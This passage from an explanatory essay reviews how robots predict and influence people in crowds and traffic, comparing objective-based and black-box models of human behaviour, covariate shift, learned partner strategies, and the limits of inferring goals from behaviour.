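where J is the cost of an outcome, and a larger σ makes the robot more averse to unpredictable costs. With unconditional forecasts, the robot was unsafe at σ = 0 and too timid at σ = 1. With conditional forecasts it had no collisions at either setting, and it did best on average at σ = 1. There were only five runs per setting, so the lack of collisions is encouraging but weak evidence.

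Trautman had considered conditional forecasts for crowds and rejected them. Trautman argued in the thesis that they assume the robot can control everyone around it, so they would produce an "obnoxious" and potentially dangerous robot. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about self-driving cars in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*. If the planner treats the car as acting and everyone else as reacting, it may come to predict that others will always get out of the way.

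Recordings can mislead a learned predictor in the direction that Trautman feared, even if it expects people to yield only as often as they did in the data. Suppose that half of the people at the doorway in the earlier example hang back, and yield 80% of the time if the robot keeps going. The other half stride on, and yield 20% of the time. The robot's old software kept going for 40 of the 50 people who hung back but for only 10 of the 50 who strode on. People yielded in 34 of the 50 encounters in which it kept going, so the recorded yield rate is 68%, and the expected penalty for keeping going is 0.32 × 8, or about 2.6. Slowing down carries a penalty of 3, so the new planner always keeps going. But only 50% of all people yield to a robot that always keeps going, so the real expected penalty is 4.

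The designer can fix this by recording whether people hang back, or by having the robot sometimes choose its action at random. Ivanovic and colleagues point to research on gathering data in ways that separate cause from correlation. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios* (2026) centres on how much a specific robot action changes the outcome of an encounter.

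If the predictor receives the robot's whole plan at once, the people in its forecast may react to moves the robot has not made yet. *PRECOG* (2019), an early conditional forecaster for traffic, avoids this by generating the future one step at a time, so that people's next moves depend only on what the robot has already done. Mustafa and colleagues do the same with SMART, an existing traffic network that generates everyone's movements step by step. The planner fixes the robot car's steps, and the network generates everyone else's. *INTERACT* also uses SMART this way, without retraining it.

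To avoid the bias towards aggressive driving, Mustafa and colleagues sample several possible reactions to each plan and penalise the risk of collision across all of them. Plans that make the other driver's intentions clear tend to score well because reducing uncertainty lowers that risk. The car may therefore inch forward to see whether the other driver yields, as human drivers do, although nobody programmed it to gather information. In simulation, this planner was safer and more efficient than planners that fix their forecasts before choosing a plan.

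### How small errors grow

Conditional forecasts are useful only if they are accurate for the plans the robot considers, and covariate shift can reduce that accuracy. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) notes that the interactions a deployed robot records depend on the model of people it used for planning.

The bound that Swamy and colleagues cite, in which errors grow with εT², comes from a simple worst case. Suppose the predictor has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step, as long as the situation resembles its training data. After its first mistake, the predicted situation is unfamiliar, and it gets every later step wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 spoils all T steps, one at step 2 spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

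ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of T. With a 1% error rate, the numbers look like this:

| Steps ahead | Wrong steps if each mistake stays isolated | Wrong steps if no mistake is ever corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 |

Real predictors usually fall somewhere in between. If each mistake affects about three steps before the forecast recovers, a 40-step forecast has about 1.2 wrong steps, and doubling its length only doubles the number of wrong steps. Training a predictor partly on its own output, as the Stanford team did, is meant to help it recover from mistakes.

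Frequent replanning also helps, because each new forecast starts from people's actual positions. But it can't undo the change in the robot's own behaviour, which may keep a whole encounter outside the training data. The planner's search makes this worse. Among thousands of candidate plans, some will look good only because the predictor is wrong about them, and the planner is more likely to choose those. The robot can then fail at something as basic as a lane merge, as the black-box driving models that Swamy and colleagues tested did.

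### Recordings without robots

Covariate shift can start before the robot makes any decisions, because many recordings contain no robots. Neither the Stanford lane-swap data nor the pedestrian recordings that Nishimura and colleagues used for training include any.

People might treat a robot differently from another person for several reasons. Two pedestrians can settle who goes first with a glance, which most robots can't return. Someone may keep well away from an unfamiliar machine, or step in front of it to see whether it stops. A driver who is sure that a robot car will always brake has less reason to let it in. These effects change behaviour in different ways, so a designer can't correct for them simply by making the predictor more cautious. The designer also can't measure how large they are from recordings of people interacting with each other.

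Such recordings are also a poor test of how a robot behaves. Nishimura and colleagues ran their robot in simulation among replayed pedestrians that could not react to it, so they switched off conditional forecasts for those tests. Because replayed pedestrians never make room, a robot that correctly expects people to step aside will do badly among them, and a robot that freezes may look sensible.

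People also treat robots differently as they gain experience with them. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, give the example of a commuter who keeps meeting the same robot car. The first time the car slows down, the commuter slows down too. If the commuter saw no reason for it to slow, they drive around it the next day. A predictor that treats each encounter separately can't anticipate that change.

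### Learning a partner's strategy across encounters

Xie and colleagues developed LILI, a method for robots that meet the same partner repeatedly. It assumes that the partner follows one strategy during an encounter and may switch before the next, depending on what happened. The robot never observes the strategy directly, so it represents it as a *latent strategy*, z, which is a short list of numbers (eight in these experiments).

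After each encounter, the robot has a record of the situations it was in, the actions it took and the rewards it received. A neural network called an encoder turns this record into a prediction of the partner's next z. Nobody labels the strategies, so a second network, the decoder, provides the training signal. It receives the predicted z along with the robot's situation and action at each step of the next encounter, and predicts the robot's next situation and reward. If z contains no useful information about the partner, these predictions will be poor, and training adjusts both networks to improve them.

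So z describes only how the partner affects the robot. It doesn't have to represent a goal or even fully describe the partner's actions.

The robot learns its own behaviour by trial and error, with the predicted z as an extra input. It could simply try to do as well as possible in the current encounter, given the partner's expected strategy. LILI instead maximises

Σ_i γ^i · E[ total reward in encounter i ]

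where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later encounters count for less. This is what leads to steering. The robot's actions today affect the partner's strategy tomorrow, so it can pay to accept a lower reward now in exchange for an easier partner later. There is no separate reward for influencing anyone.

In the simplest simulation, the robot had to get close to an invisible target on a circle. The target moved one step clockwise if the robot finished an encounter inside the circle, and one step anticlockwise if it finished outside. A version of LILI optimised only for the current encounter learned to follow the target accurately around the circle. The full version learned to finish alternately inside and outside the circle, which kept the target near the robot's starting point. Its final score was −0.72, compared with −0.54 for a robot that could see the target and −5.05 for ordinary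 trial-and-error learning with no model of the partner.

The method worked less well when the target's movements depended on more past encounters. The score fell to −1.74 when they depended on the last 5 encounters and to −4.49 when they depended on the last 11, which was not much better than ordinary learning. Xie and colleagues expect people to react mainly to recent encounters, but they did not test this. The method would work poorly with someone who still reacts to a bad experience from months ago.

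They also had two robot arms play air hockey. The striker shot to the left, middle or right, and always changed its aim to avoid the spot where the blocker had last been. Random movement blocked 18% of shots. Ordinary trial-and-error learning reached 44%, mostly by defending one side, while LILI blocked 91 of the last 100 shots. The blocker also earned a bonus for stopping shots on the left. With LILI, 41% of shots went left, compared with about a third for the version that did not plan across encounters. (The striker never shot to the same place twice in a row, so the maximum was about 50%.)

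The evidence with people is much more limited. One expert player, who also aimed away from the last block, took 40 shots at a robot trained with ordinary learning, which blocked 18, and 40 at one trained with LILI, which blocked 29. This version of LILI only anticipates the opponent's next strategy. The version that steers opponents had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, which failed too often against imperfect human shots. Pandemic restrictions prevented a larger study, so the experiments show steering only with machine opponents and adaptation to only one person.

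Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, took the idea further. Learning how a partner's strategy changes takes a lot of data, so they trained the robot to make the partner settle on one strategy. They compare this to beach volleyball, where a player can step back from a ball that falls between two teammates, so that the other player knows to take it. The robot's reward is

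R = (1 − β) · R_task − β · d(z_j, z_(j−1))

where d measures how much the partner's predicted strategy changed between one encounter and the next, and β sets how much stability matters. In most of the experiments the strategies fell into distinct groups, and d was simply 1 if the group changed and 0 if it did not.

In a driving simulation, the robot repeatedly had to overtake a slower car before an obstacle in the middle lane. If it moved to the left lane early enough, the other driver kept right the next time. Otherwise, the driver cut into whichever lane the robot had used before. Only the robot with the stability reward learned to avoid all collisions. In another task, a simulated speaker used code words to tell the robot where to go, and kept the same code only if the robot passed close by. The robot learned to make this detour every time. LILI found it too, but gave it up because it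 lowered the immediate reward.

All of these results come from simulations with partners that followed fixed rules. The method also depends on there being a stable strategy that gives the robot at least as much reward as the alternatives. A worker who likes to vary the order of their tasks might find that the robot has made every order but one inconvenient.

### Help or manipulation?

Xie and colleagues write that the robot "traps" its target on the circle and "manipulates" the hockey striker. The same procedure would be more troubling with people than with a simulated dot. Suppose the commuter stops overtaking the robot car and starts to follow it, either because following gives a smoother journey or because the robot once swerved alarmingly when the commuter tried to pass. If the commuter drives the same way afterwards in both cases, the robot gets the same rewards and learns the same z.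 Because the robot doesn't represent what the commuter wants, it can't distinguish helping the commuter from manipulating them, and nothing in its training favours one over the other.

Designers can reduce the problem by penalising visible signs of harm, such as hard braking, near-collisions or long delays. These penalties cover only the harms that somebody thought of and a sensor can detect, so they would miss a commuter who gives up a favourite route.

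Defenders of black-box methods can reply that robots with explicit models of people's goals also steer people. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a common approach in which the robot estimates a person's reward function, then chooses actions that move the person towards situations where they will do what the robot's objective requires.

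Their own robot steers people in order to find out what they want. It has a list of possible goals, with a set of plausible ways to pursue each one, and it looks for *critical decision points*, where different goals would lead to different next actions. It scores a situation s by adding up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

M(s) = Σ_(i<j) D(π_i, π_j)

Here π_i gives the probabilities of the person's next action if they have goal i, and D measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. In one example, a robot helps someone who may be making a parfait or oatmeal. Both need a spoon, so the robot would learn nothing about the person's goal from seeing them fetch one. It fetches the spoon itself, which leaves the person to reach for the sugar or the salt. Ghose and colleagues describe this as "effectively pushing" people towards actions that reveal their goal. Across 30 recipes,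 and in a game of hide-and-seek, their method identified goals earlier and more accurately than the methods they compared it with.

The cooking robot uses what it learns about the person to help them. The hide-and-seek robot uses the same method to work out the hider's strategy and catch them sooner. That is fair in a game, but it shows that a robot can represent someone's goal well and still work against it.

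Suppose the robot at the doorway learns that 95% of people yield if it lurches forward. Its expected penalty falls to 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, so a planner with a black-box model will lurch. A planner with an objective-based model may have learned that people dislike near-collisions and waiting, so it can calculate that lurching makes them worse off. But it will still lurch unless the designer has put the person's interests into the robot's reward. The objective-based model gives the designer an estimate of those interests to use in the reward, though the estimate may be wrong.

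Either robot could also tell the person more about what it is doing. Ghose and colleagues prefer steering to asking because questions can be a burden and people can't always talk while they work. But a cooking robot could explain once, before anyone starts, that it will delay some steps until it has inferred what the person is making, and the person could then object.

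## Which approach needs less data, and which copes better with error?

Before choosing a model of people, a robot's designers need to know how many encounters the model takes to learn and how badly the robot behaves when the model is wrong. Swamy and colleagues compared all three approaches on both counts in a simulated driving task, because a comparison on real roads would have been extremely expensive and would have meant letting badly trained robots fail around people. Following a practice from control theory, they tested the methods on a system simple enough that researchers know the right answer, since a method that struggles there is unlikely to work in traffic.

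### The planner behind the comparison

The objective-based robot in this comparison uses a planner from *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016). The planner runs two searches, one inside the other:

u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

R_H and R_R are the total rewards of the person and the robot over the planning horizon. For each plan the robot considers, the inner search finds the driver's best response. The outer search then picks the plan that gives the robot the highest reward, given that response. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes this as a leader–follower game, in which the robot moves first and the person reacts. This setup keeps each side from endlessly predicting the other's predictions,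 but only by assuming that the driver knows the robot's plan. Swamy and colleagues call this assumption very strong, because it amounts to the driver reading the robot's mind.

The planner makes a car assertive. The car merges in front of a driver because it predicts that the driver will brake, and it blocks two lanes to get someone to move into a third. At a four-way stop, it backs up slightly so that the other driver goes first. Nobody programmed these moves as signals. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues shows that the same car waits and merges behind the driver when it treats them as a moving obstacle.

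The team also built a version that probes the driver. Its reward is

H(b_t) − H(b_(t+1)) + λ · r_goal

where b is the robot's belief about the driver's reward weights, H measures how uncertain that belief is, and λ sets how much ordinary driving goals count. The car therefore earns points for actions that reveal something, such as inching into an intersection to see whether the other driver lets it through. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, report that probing estimated drivers' characteristics significantly better than passive observation did. That result doesn't show how the planner would do against a predictor learned from behaviour, which is the gap that the Berkeley comparison set out to fill.

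### A merge with a simulated driver

The task takes place on a three-lane road. The robot car starts in the middle lane, ahead of a human-driven car that is in the middle or left lane. Further on, two trucks occupy the middle and right lanes. The robot does best if it merges left in front of the human, who will make room. If it waits for the human to pass, it loses a lot of progress.

The "human" is a program. At every step it looks five steps ahead and minimises a weighted sum of five costs. Two are bell-shaped curves that rise as the car gets close to the robot or to the edge of a lane. The third is minus the distance travelled, so progress lowers the total. The fourth penalises harsh driving:

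exp(a − a_max) + exp(ω − ω_max)

where a is acceleration, ω is the rate of turning, and a_max and ω_max are the driver's comfortable limits. The fifth rises exponentially as the car leaves the road. Swamy and colleagues adjusted the weights by hand until the car drove plausibly. The program also receives the robot's plan, so it matches the objective-based robot's assumptions exactly. That robot only has to discover the weights.

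Both the objective-based robot and the black-box robots began with recordings of the simulated human driving alone. These taught them that drivers keep to their lane and accelerate to the speed limit, but nothing about how drivers respond to another car. They then learned from different kinds of encounters:

| Robot | Data about reactions to other cars | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Objective-based | The human's responses to another car making various manoeuvres | Highest reward, with the least data |
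| Black box, off-policy | The same kind of recordings | No apparent improvement |
| Black box, on-policy | The robot's own encounters, with retraining between rounds | No apparent improvement |
| Black box, idealised | The robot's own encounters, plus encounters in which it already drives optimally | Almost as good, with about 100 times as much data |
| Model-free | The robot's own encounters | Worse, with several orders of magnitude more data than the black box |

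Suppose an objective-based robot can learn a task from 100 encounters. At these ratios, an idealised black box would need about 10,000 and a model-free robot probably millions. With 50 encounters a day, the objective-based robot would take two days, the idealised black box almost seven months, and the model-free robot decades.

### Why the objective-based robot learned so quickly

With no data about reactions, the objective-based robot could make progress along the road but had not learned to avoid the other driver. It needed few encounters to learn this because the model's structure already supplied most of what it needed. Recordings of a car driving alone can reveal the weights on lane-keeping, progress, smoothness and staying on the road, but not the weight on closeness to other cars, so the encounters had to supply little more than that weight.

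Suppose a driver who brakes loses 2 points of progress. In one encounter, braking would reduce the closeness measure by 0.8, and the driver brakes. If the driver always picks the better option, the weight w on closeness satisfies 0.8w > 2, so w is above 2.5. In a second encounter, braking would reduce closeness by only 0.4, and the driver carries on, so w is below 5. These two observations are enough to predict the driver's choice in some new situations. If the robot cuts in more sharply and braking would reduce closeness by 0.9, the driver will brake for any w between 2.5 and 5. If the reduction is only 0.3, the driver will carry on.

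A black box has no such number to pin down. The network that Swamy and colleagues used has more than 32,000 adjustable weights between its three layers, and nothing in it implies that a driver who brakes for one car will brake for another in a slightly different position. It has to learn that from examples. (The number of weights isn't decisive in itself, since large networks can generalise well, but they need data that cover the situations that matter.)

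The off-policy recordings didn't show how drivers respond when a robot merges. The on-policy robot could in principle have collected those examples itself, but nothing in its training led it to try merging. If its first model predicts that the human will hold their speed whatever the robot does, the robot calculates that merging would cause a collision, so it waits and the human drives past, as predicted. Retraining on this data improves the model's predictions of what drivers do when a robot waits, but the model never learns that they make room for one that merges.

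Random experiments would break this circle, but a car that merges at random would be unsafe on a public road. The idealised version instead takes its extra data from encounters in which the robot drives as though it knew exactly how the human would respond, which is what it is supposed to learn. Swamy and colleagues included it because the best manoeuvre for a robot may sometimes be one that people already use with each other, in which case recordings of people could supply the examples. The Stanford lane-swap recordings, for instance, show both drivers who go first and drivers who hold back. A black box can therefore learn from recordings of people, provided that they contain the manoeuvre the robot ought to make.

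Even with the idealised black box, the robot did not perform quite as well. It learned to get past the human, but less smoothly. The paper's explanation is that a planner tries many nearby plans during its search, and the model may be accurate for the plan the robot ends up following but not for the others.

Model-free learning also had to learn how cars move as well as how people react. The researchers let it practise alone first, without counting that practice towards the data it used, but this barely helped once another driver appeared. Another disadvantage was that the simulated human responds to the robot's plan, and a model-free robot has no explicit plan. When the researchers removed that dependence in a follow-up experiment, the results were similar.

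A hundredfold difference in data matters less to designers who can collect plenty of it. Waymo's 447,000 hours of driving contain many ordinary merges, so needing 10,000 examples of one is not a problem. A factory robot that works with three people may never collect that many. The source of the data can matter more than the amount. In the Berkeley task, only the objective-based robot could learn all it needed without having to interact with people while it still drove badly.

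### Drivers who break the assumptions

Real drivers don't maximise a sum of five features, so Swamy and colleagues changed the simulated human in seven ways and repeated the comparison without the model-free robot. The black box in these tests was the version they call "robust", which learned over repeated rounds of interaction.

| Altered driver | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Cannot see cars in its blind spots | Objective-based robot stays ahead |
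| Protective of blind spots | Dislikes having a car in its blind spots | Objective-based robot stays ahead |
| Lane prediction | Swerves away if the robot angles slightly towards its lane | Objective-based robot stays ahead |
| Bounded controls | Has half the usual limits on acceleration and turning | Both do worse, and the objective-based robot stays ahead |
| Non-isotropic distance | Has a different sensitivity to cars beside it and cars in front or behind | Black box overtakes after 900 samples |
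| Myopic | Plans one step ahead instead of five | Black box overtakes after about 500 samples |
| Panicking | Drives slowly, and stops at once if a car is less than two car lengths behind | Black box does far better |

The first three results are weaker evidence of robustness than they look, because the altered drivers behaved much like the original one in these tests. The robot was almost never in the human's blind spot, and the cars started in the same lane, so the swerving rule had no effect. These results show that a wrong assumption does no harm when it concerns something that rarely happens.

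The myopic driver looks only one step ahead, so the objective-based robot could not represent its behaviour with any set of weights. That robot settled on a full lane change after about 250 samples. By 2,500 samples, the black box had learned to stay in the lane and force the other car out of it. This scored higher on the robot's reward, which was entirely selfish, but few human drivers would call it an improvement. With the panicking driver, however, the objective-based robot barely got past the stationary car, while the black box changed lanes and passed it smoothly at full speed.

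The researchers also took models trained on the original human and tested them on the altered drivers without retraining. All of the models did worse, especially where the changes were large. But the objective-based model did better than the black box in every case, including those where a retrained black box would have beaten it easily. The likely reason is covariate shift: the black box had closely fitted a narrow range of encounters, and the altered drivers took it outside that range.

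A robot that moves to a new city may do better at first with an objective-based model, even a poor one. Once it has collected enough data from encounters with people there, a black-box model may work better.

### When a wrong forecast leads to a better plan

The objective-based robot often did well with drivers whose behaviour contradicted its model. Swamy and colleagues found that this was partly because its predictions, though inaccurate, happened to work well with a short planning horizon.

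Suppose a robot is stuck behind a slow truck, and the driver in the next lane makes room, but slowly. If the robot merges, it loses 4 points over the next five steps because the cars are uncomfortably close, and nothing after that. If it stays behind the truck, it loses 2 points over five steps but 8 over twenty. Merging loses less over twenty steps, but a robot that looks only five steps ahead will stay behind the truck, even if it predicts the driver's behaviour correctly.

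Now suppose the robot's model wrongly predicts that the driver will make room at once, so the penalty for merging seems to be only 1 point. Since 1 is less than 2, the robot merges, which is the right decision. The error in predicting the driver has cancelled out the error of using a horizon too short to account for the truck. If engineers then improved the prediction but left the horizon alone, the robot would perform worse. If the driver refused to make room, the same wrong prediction could cause a crash.

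This makes it risky to infer from a robot's success that it understands people, or to choose a predictor by accuracy alone. A designer can separate prediction error from the error caused by a short planning horizon by scoring the predictions directly and by testing the same predictor with a longer horizon. If more accurate predictions make the robot perform worse when it plans five steps ahead but better when it plans twenty, the short horizon is the problem.

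### What changed between the two versions

The first published version, from March 2019, is more favourable to black boxes than the revised one. In the original abstract, Swamy and colleagues write that objective-based methods need significantly less data and cope better with covariate shift, but that black-box approaches "eventually dominate" when enough interaction data is available. They left this last conclusion out of the revised abstract.

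The task had also changed. In the first version, the robot came up behind a human driver and tried to get them to move out of the way. The researchers later realised that most wrong predictions still had the human leaving the lane, so a robot could choose the right plan with a bad model. They designed the three-lane merge so that predicting the robot's influence on the human mattered more.

In the revised results, a black box overtakes the objective-based robot only for the three altered drivers at the bottom of the table. None does so when the human is unaltered, as expected, because the objective-based model is then exactly right and extra flexibility cannot improve it. Swamy and colleagues still expect that in other tasks, objective-based models will generally be more useful when data is scarce and black boxes when it is plentiful.

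The revised paper seems to mix results from the two tasks, however, so it is hard to be sure which task some of the altered-driver results belong to. Its description of the merge has the robot starting ahead of the human, but its discussion has the robot passing from behind, and the panicking driver reacts to a car close behind it. The numbers don't fit together well either. The paper reports a hundredfold gap in data, yet the black box began to outperform the objective-based robot with the myopic driver after 500 samples, only twice as many as the objective-based robot needed to settle. The paper also states in one passage that black boxes do almost as well if they learn on-policy, but its summary of findings states that on-policy data was not enough without targeted exploration. The order of the methods is therefore more trustworthy than the exact ratios.

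### What a simulated driver can show

Swamy and colleagues deliberately gave the objective-based model a large advantage by building the simulated human from reward features. They wanted to know how much data a correct model of people would save, which requires a simulated human that matches the model. The result is a best case, so it doesn't show how much data an imperfect model of real drivers would save.

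The failure of on-policy learning doesn't depend on the human having a reward function. Any driver who makes room only for a robot that starts to merge would cause the same problem, because a robot that expects no room will never start merging. Real drivers plausibly behave like this much of the time.

The tests with altered drivers are less informative about people. Each broke only one or two assumptions, and every driver except the panicking one still planned by weighing the benefits and drawbacks of its actions. A real driver might have blind spots, look only a second ahead and panic occasionally, all on the same journey. People in the same situation also do different things, which is a main argument for black boxes. The simulation leaves this out because the driver always picks its best action, so a predictor gains nothing by allowing for more than one response.

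Finally, such a comparison depends on the features that the designer gives the objective-based model. The simulation was built so that these features were correct, but nobody knows all the relevant features for driving on a real road.

### Tests with real people

Several studies have tested parts of this account on real behaviour, though none repeats the full comparison. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) challenge the objective-based driver model most directly, in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*. They rebuilt the driver model from Sadigh's planner and fitted it to drone recordings of German motorways. The model's four features were keeping a preferred speed, staying in lane, staying on the road and avoiding collisions.

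From the recordings they extracted 5,581 lane changes to the left and tried to estimate a separate set of weights for each. The estimation failed for 2,302 of them, often apparently because the procedure moved towards weights that rewarded drivers for deviating from their preferred speed. They then gave the other 3,279 models what should have been an easy test. Each model drove in the same situation it had been fitted to and was given the exact future movements of the surrounding cars.

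| What the fitted model did | Share of 3,279 cases |
|---|---|
| Changed lanes, as the real driver had | 40.2% |
| Collided with another car | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane behind another car | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

If the failed estimates count as well, the model reproduced only 24% of the lane changes. When it did change lanes, it did so too late, about two seconds from hitting the car in front at current speeds. The real drivers typically changed lanes when they were about five seconds away.

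Siebinga and colleagues traced many of the collisions to the model's collision-avoidance feature, which depended only on distance. When a real driver moved into a gap beside another car, the model could fit this behaviour only with a low weight on closeness. With that low weight, the penalty for nearing the car ahead was too small to trigger a lane change, and the model drove into it. Learning the weights from data had made the flawed feature more harmful than it would have been with weights chosen by hand. A driver may well accept a small distance when the other car is moving at the same speed, so the researchers recommend features based on the time left before collision.

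In their view, more data would help only slightly, because it would improve the weights without changing the features. An objective-based model needs few examples because its designer has already decided what can matter to a driver, and it can fail in this way for the same reason.

The study's model looked only a fifth of a second ahead, which is much too short to capture the benefit of overtaking a truck, and the researchers did not test a longer horizon. They also fitted each model to a single lane change and did not test a black box on the same recordings. The results are therefore strong evidence against this version of the driver model, but they don't show that a learned predictor would have done better with the same data.

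*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) compared the two kinds of predictor on recordings of pairs of people playing a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. A model based on noisy rationality predicted players' next actions no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens. Behaviour cloning, trained on recordings of other games, did much better.

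The trouble was that noisy rationality treats each mistake as independent of the last. Imagine someone who has walked to work by a slightly longer route four days running. If the model already knows that they want to get to the office quickly, it still predicts the shorter route on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore applied the same formula to whole policies instead of single choices:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

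J(π) is the average total reward that a person with policy π would earn. Before the person is observed, policies with a higher J(π) are more probable, but once the person has taken the long way round, policies that favour the long way become more probable. The model thus learns a person's habits while still assuming that they have a goal.

This version predicted the players almost as well as behaviour cloning. It needed no recordings of people beforehand, because the game's score provided the reward function, and it adapted to each player during a game of less than three minutes. This is good evidence that assuming a goal can reduce the data needed with real people, too. But it worked only after the researchers had replaced the standard account of human error, and in a game where the score makes the players' goal clear, whereas drivers and co-workers have no displayed score.

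Laidlaw and Dragan also trained robots to cooperate with each model. The robots trained with the new model did consistently better than those trained with noisy rationality, and nearly as well as one trained with a behaviour-cloned partner. The simulated player used for testing was itself made by behaviour cloning, which probably favoured the black box, just as the Berkeley driver favoured the objective-based model. This is less of a worry because an earlier study found that scores with such a player correlated well with scores with real people.

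In live interaction, people learn what the robot does, which adds a kind of error that recordings can't reveal. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) tested a planner of the Sadigh type with 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator. Each person met the robot car 36 times, 12 each on a motorway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car earned points for slowing the human down without a collision, and assumed the human wanted what the displayed score rewarded, mainly making progress and avoiding crashes.

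At first the robot slowed people down. By the last encounters, the online participants yielded significantly less often than at the beginning, and those in the simulator got significantly further along the road. The online results for the roundabout showed no clear change, because few people had yielded there to begin with. The simulator participants had practised without the robot until they reached expert scores, so they were probably learning about the robot and not just the controls.

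The robot wrongly assumed that people with the goals it modelled would always respond in the same way. Its model of those goals was not obviously wrong, since participants could see the score it was based on. Sagheb and colleagues similarly criticise methods that learn a hidden strategy, including LILI, for assuming that the strategy changes by a fixed rule. Black-box predictors that treat each encounter separately have the same weakness, as the commuter example showed.

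One robot tracks several ways a person might adapt and revises its estimate of which one applies. In studies with 11 people and a drone, and 20 people in a driving simulator, it kept its influence on people across more than 25 encounters better than existing methods did. This is a mixed result for a designer, because the robot can steer people towards its own goals for longer.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, a small pilot from August 2026, offers a simpler comparison with live participants. It measured how many steps people needed to finish a building task with different versions of a robot. People needed the fewest steps with the full version, which estimates the person's goal from their actions. The same robot without goal inference came second. Before any action, it gave each of four possible goals a 25% probability, including a decoy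 that no participant received. Because the rest of the robot stayed the same, the pilot isolates the value of inferring a goal better than most earlier studies. But it did not replace goal inference with a predictor learned from human behaviour, so it does not compare goal inference with a black box. Four participants stopped after 8 to 14 steps because the robot's behaviour frustrated them.

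## Can behaviour show what a person wants?

A robot may predict someone's actions well from a mistaken idea of what they want. The mistake does little harm if the robot only has to get past them, but it matters if the robot has to help them or predict what they will do after something changes. The main theoretical argument against attributing goals to people is that a person's actions always fit more than one goal, however long the robot observes them.

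### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose a worker always takes parts from the left of two bins. The left bin may be closer, or the worker may prefer the parts in it. Both explanations fit every choice so far. If the robot swaps the contents of the bins, the worker should keep reaching left if the reason was distance, but switch to the right if it was the parts.

Economists have the same problem when they infer preferences from the choices people make over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists and machine learning researchers independently arrived at closely related equations for this problem.

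Some of the ambiguity is harmless. If a person always picks the best option, doubling every reward changes none of their choices. Adding a term of this form to the reward changes nothing either:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the person's current situation, s′ is the next one, and Φ assigns an arbitrary number to every situation. The discount rate γ, which is less than 1, multiplies a reward that comes one step later. If γ = 0.99 and Φ = 1,000 for some place, the term adds 990 points when the person arrives and subtracts 1,000 one step later. That later loss counts as 990 at the time of arrival, so the two amounts cancel and the place is no more attractive than before.

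According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this is essentially the only ambiguity left under noisy rationality if the observer knows γ, how actions change the world and how noisy the person's choices are. This result is fairly reassuring, but it assumes the observer already knows how the person turns goals into actions.

### Opposite goals at a poker table

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, do not assume that people act rationally. They use the term *planner*, p, for the mapping from a reward function R to a policy π. The planner contains all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes, and any pair with p(R) = π fits the behaviour perfectly. Such a pair exists for every R, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward is. Without assumptions about the planner, even perfect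 knowledge of someone's behaviour rules out no reward function.

In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one of the 990 hands Bob could have, a pair of tens, would beat her, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by letting him win, and his manner has convinced her that he holds the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but her call is rational under either one, given what she would believe about Bob's cards in each case.

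Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that watching Alice play when she knew Bob's hand would probably show what she wants. But it would show this only to an observer who already makes many assumptions about how people choose.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that this favours absurd ones:

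| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as observed, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Wants nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the observed action, 0 for any other | Wants to do exactly what they do |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the observed action, 0 for any other | Dislikes everything they do, and always chooses the worst |

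Each of these programs is barely longer than a program for the behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour. A sensible account of a person is probably longer, since it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for goods, and the account would have to include the fact that this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This reasoning suggests that the sensible account is longer but doesn't prove it. The result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the right answer is a single character.

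The first row of the table is in effect a black-box model, so a strict preference for simplicity gives no reason to replace a black box with a model of the person's goals.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible explanation from one in which the person has the opposite reward function and a planner that seeks the worst outcome. At the doorway, the records fixed only the product βΔ, at about 0.85. The person could prefer to yield and usually do so (β = 1, Δ = 0.85), or prefer to walk on but usually pick the option they like less (β = −1, Δ = −0.85). Noisy rationality excludes the second reading by requiring β to be positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call such requirements *normative assumptions* because nobody can derive them from observation alone, although people make them about each other all the time and often agree on them.

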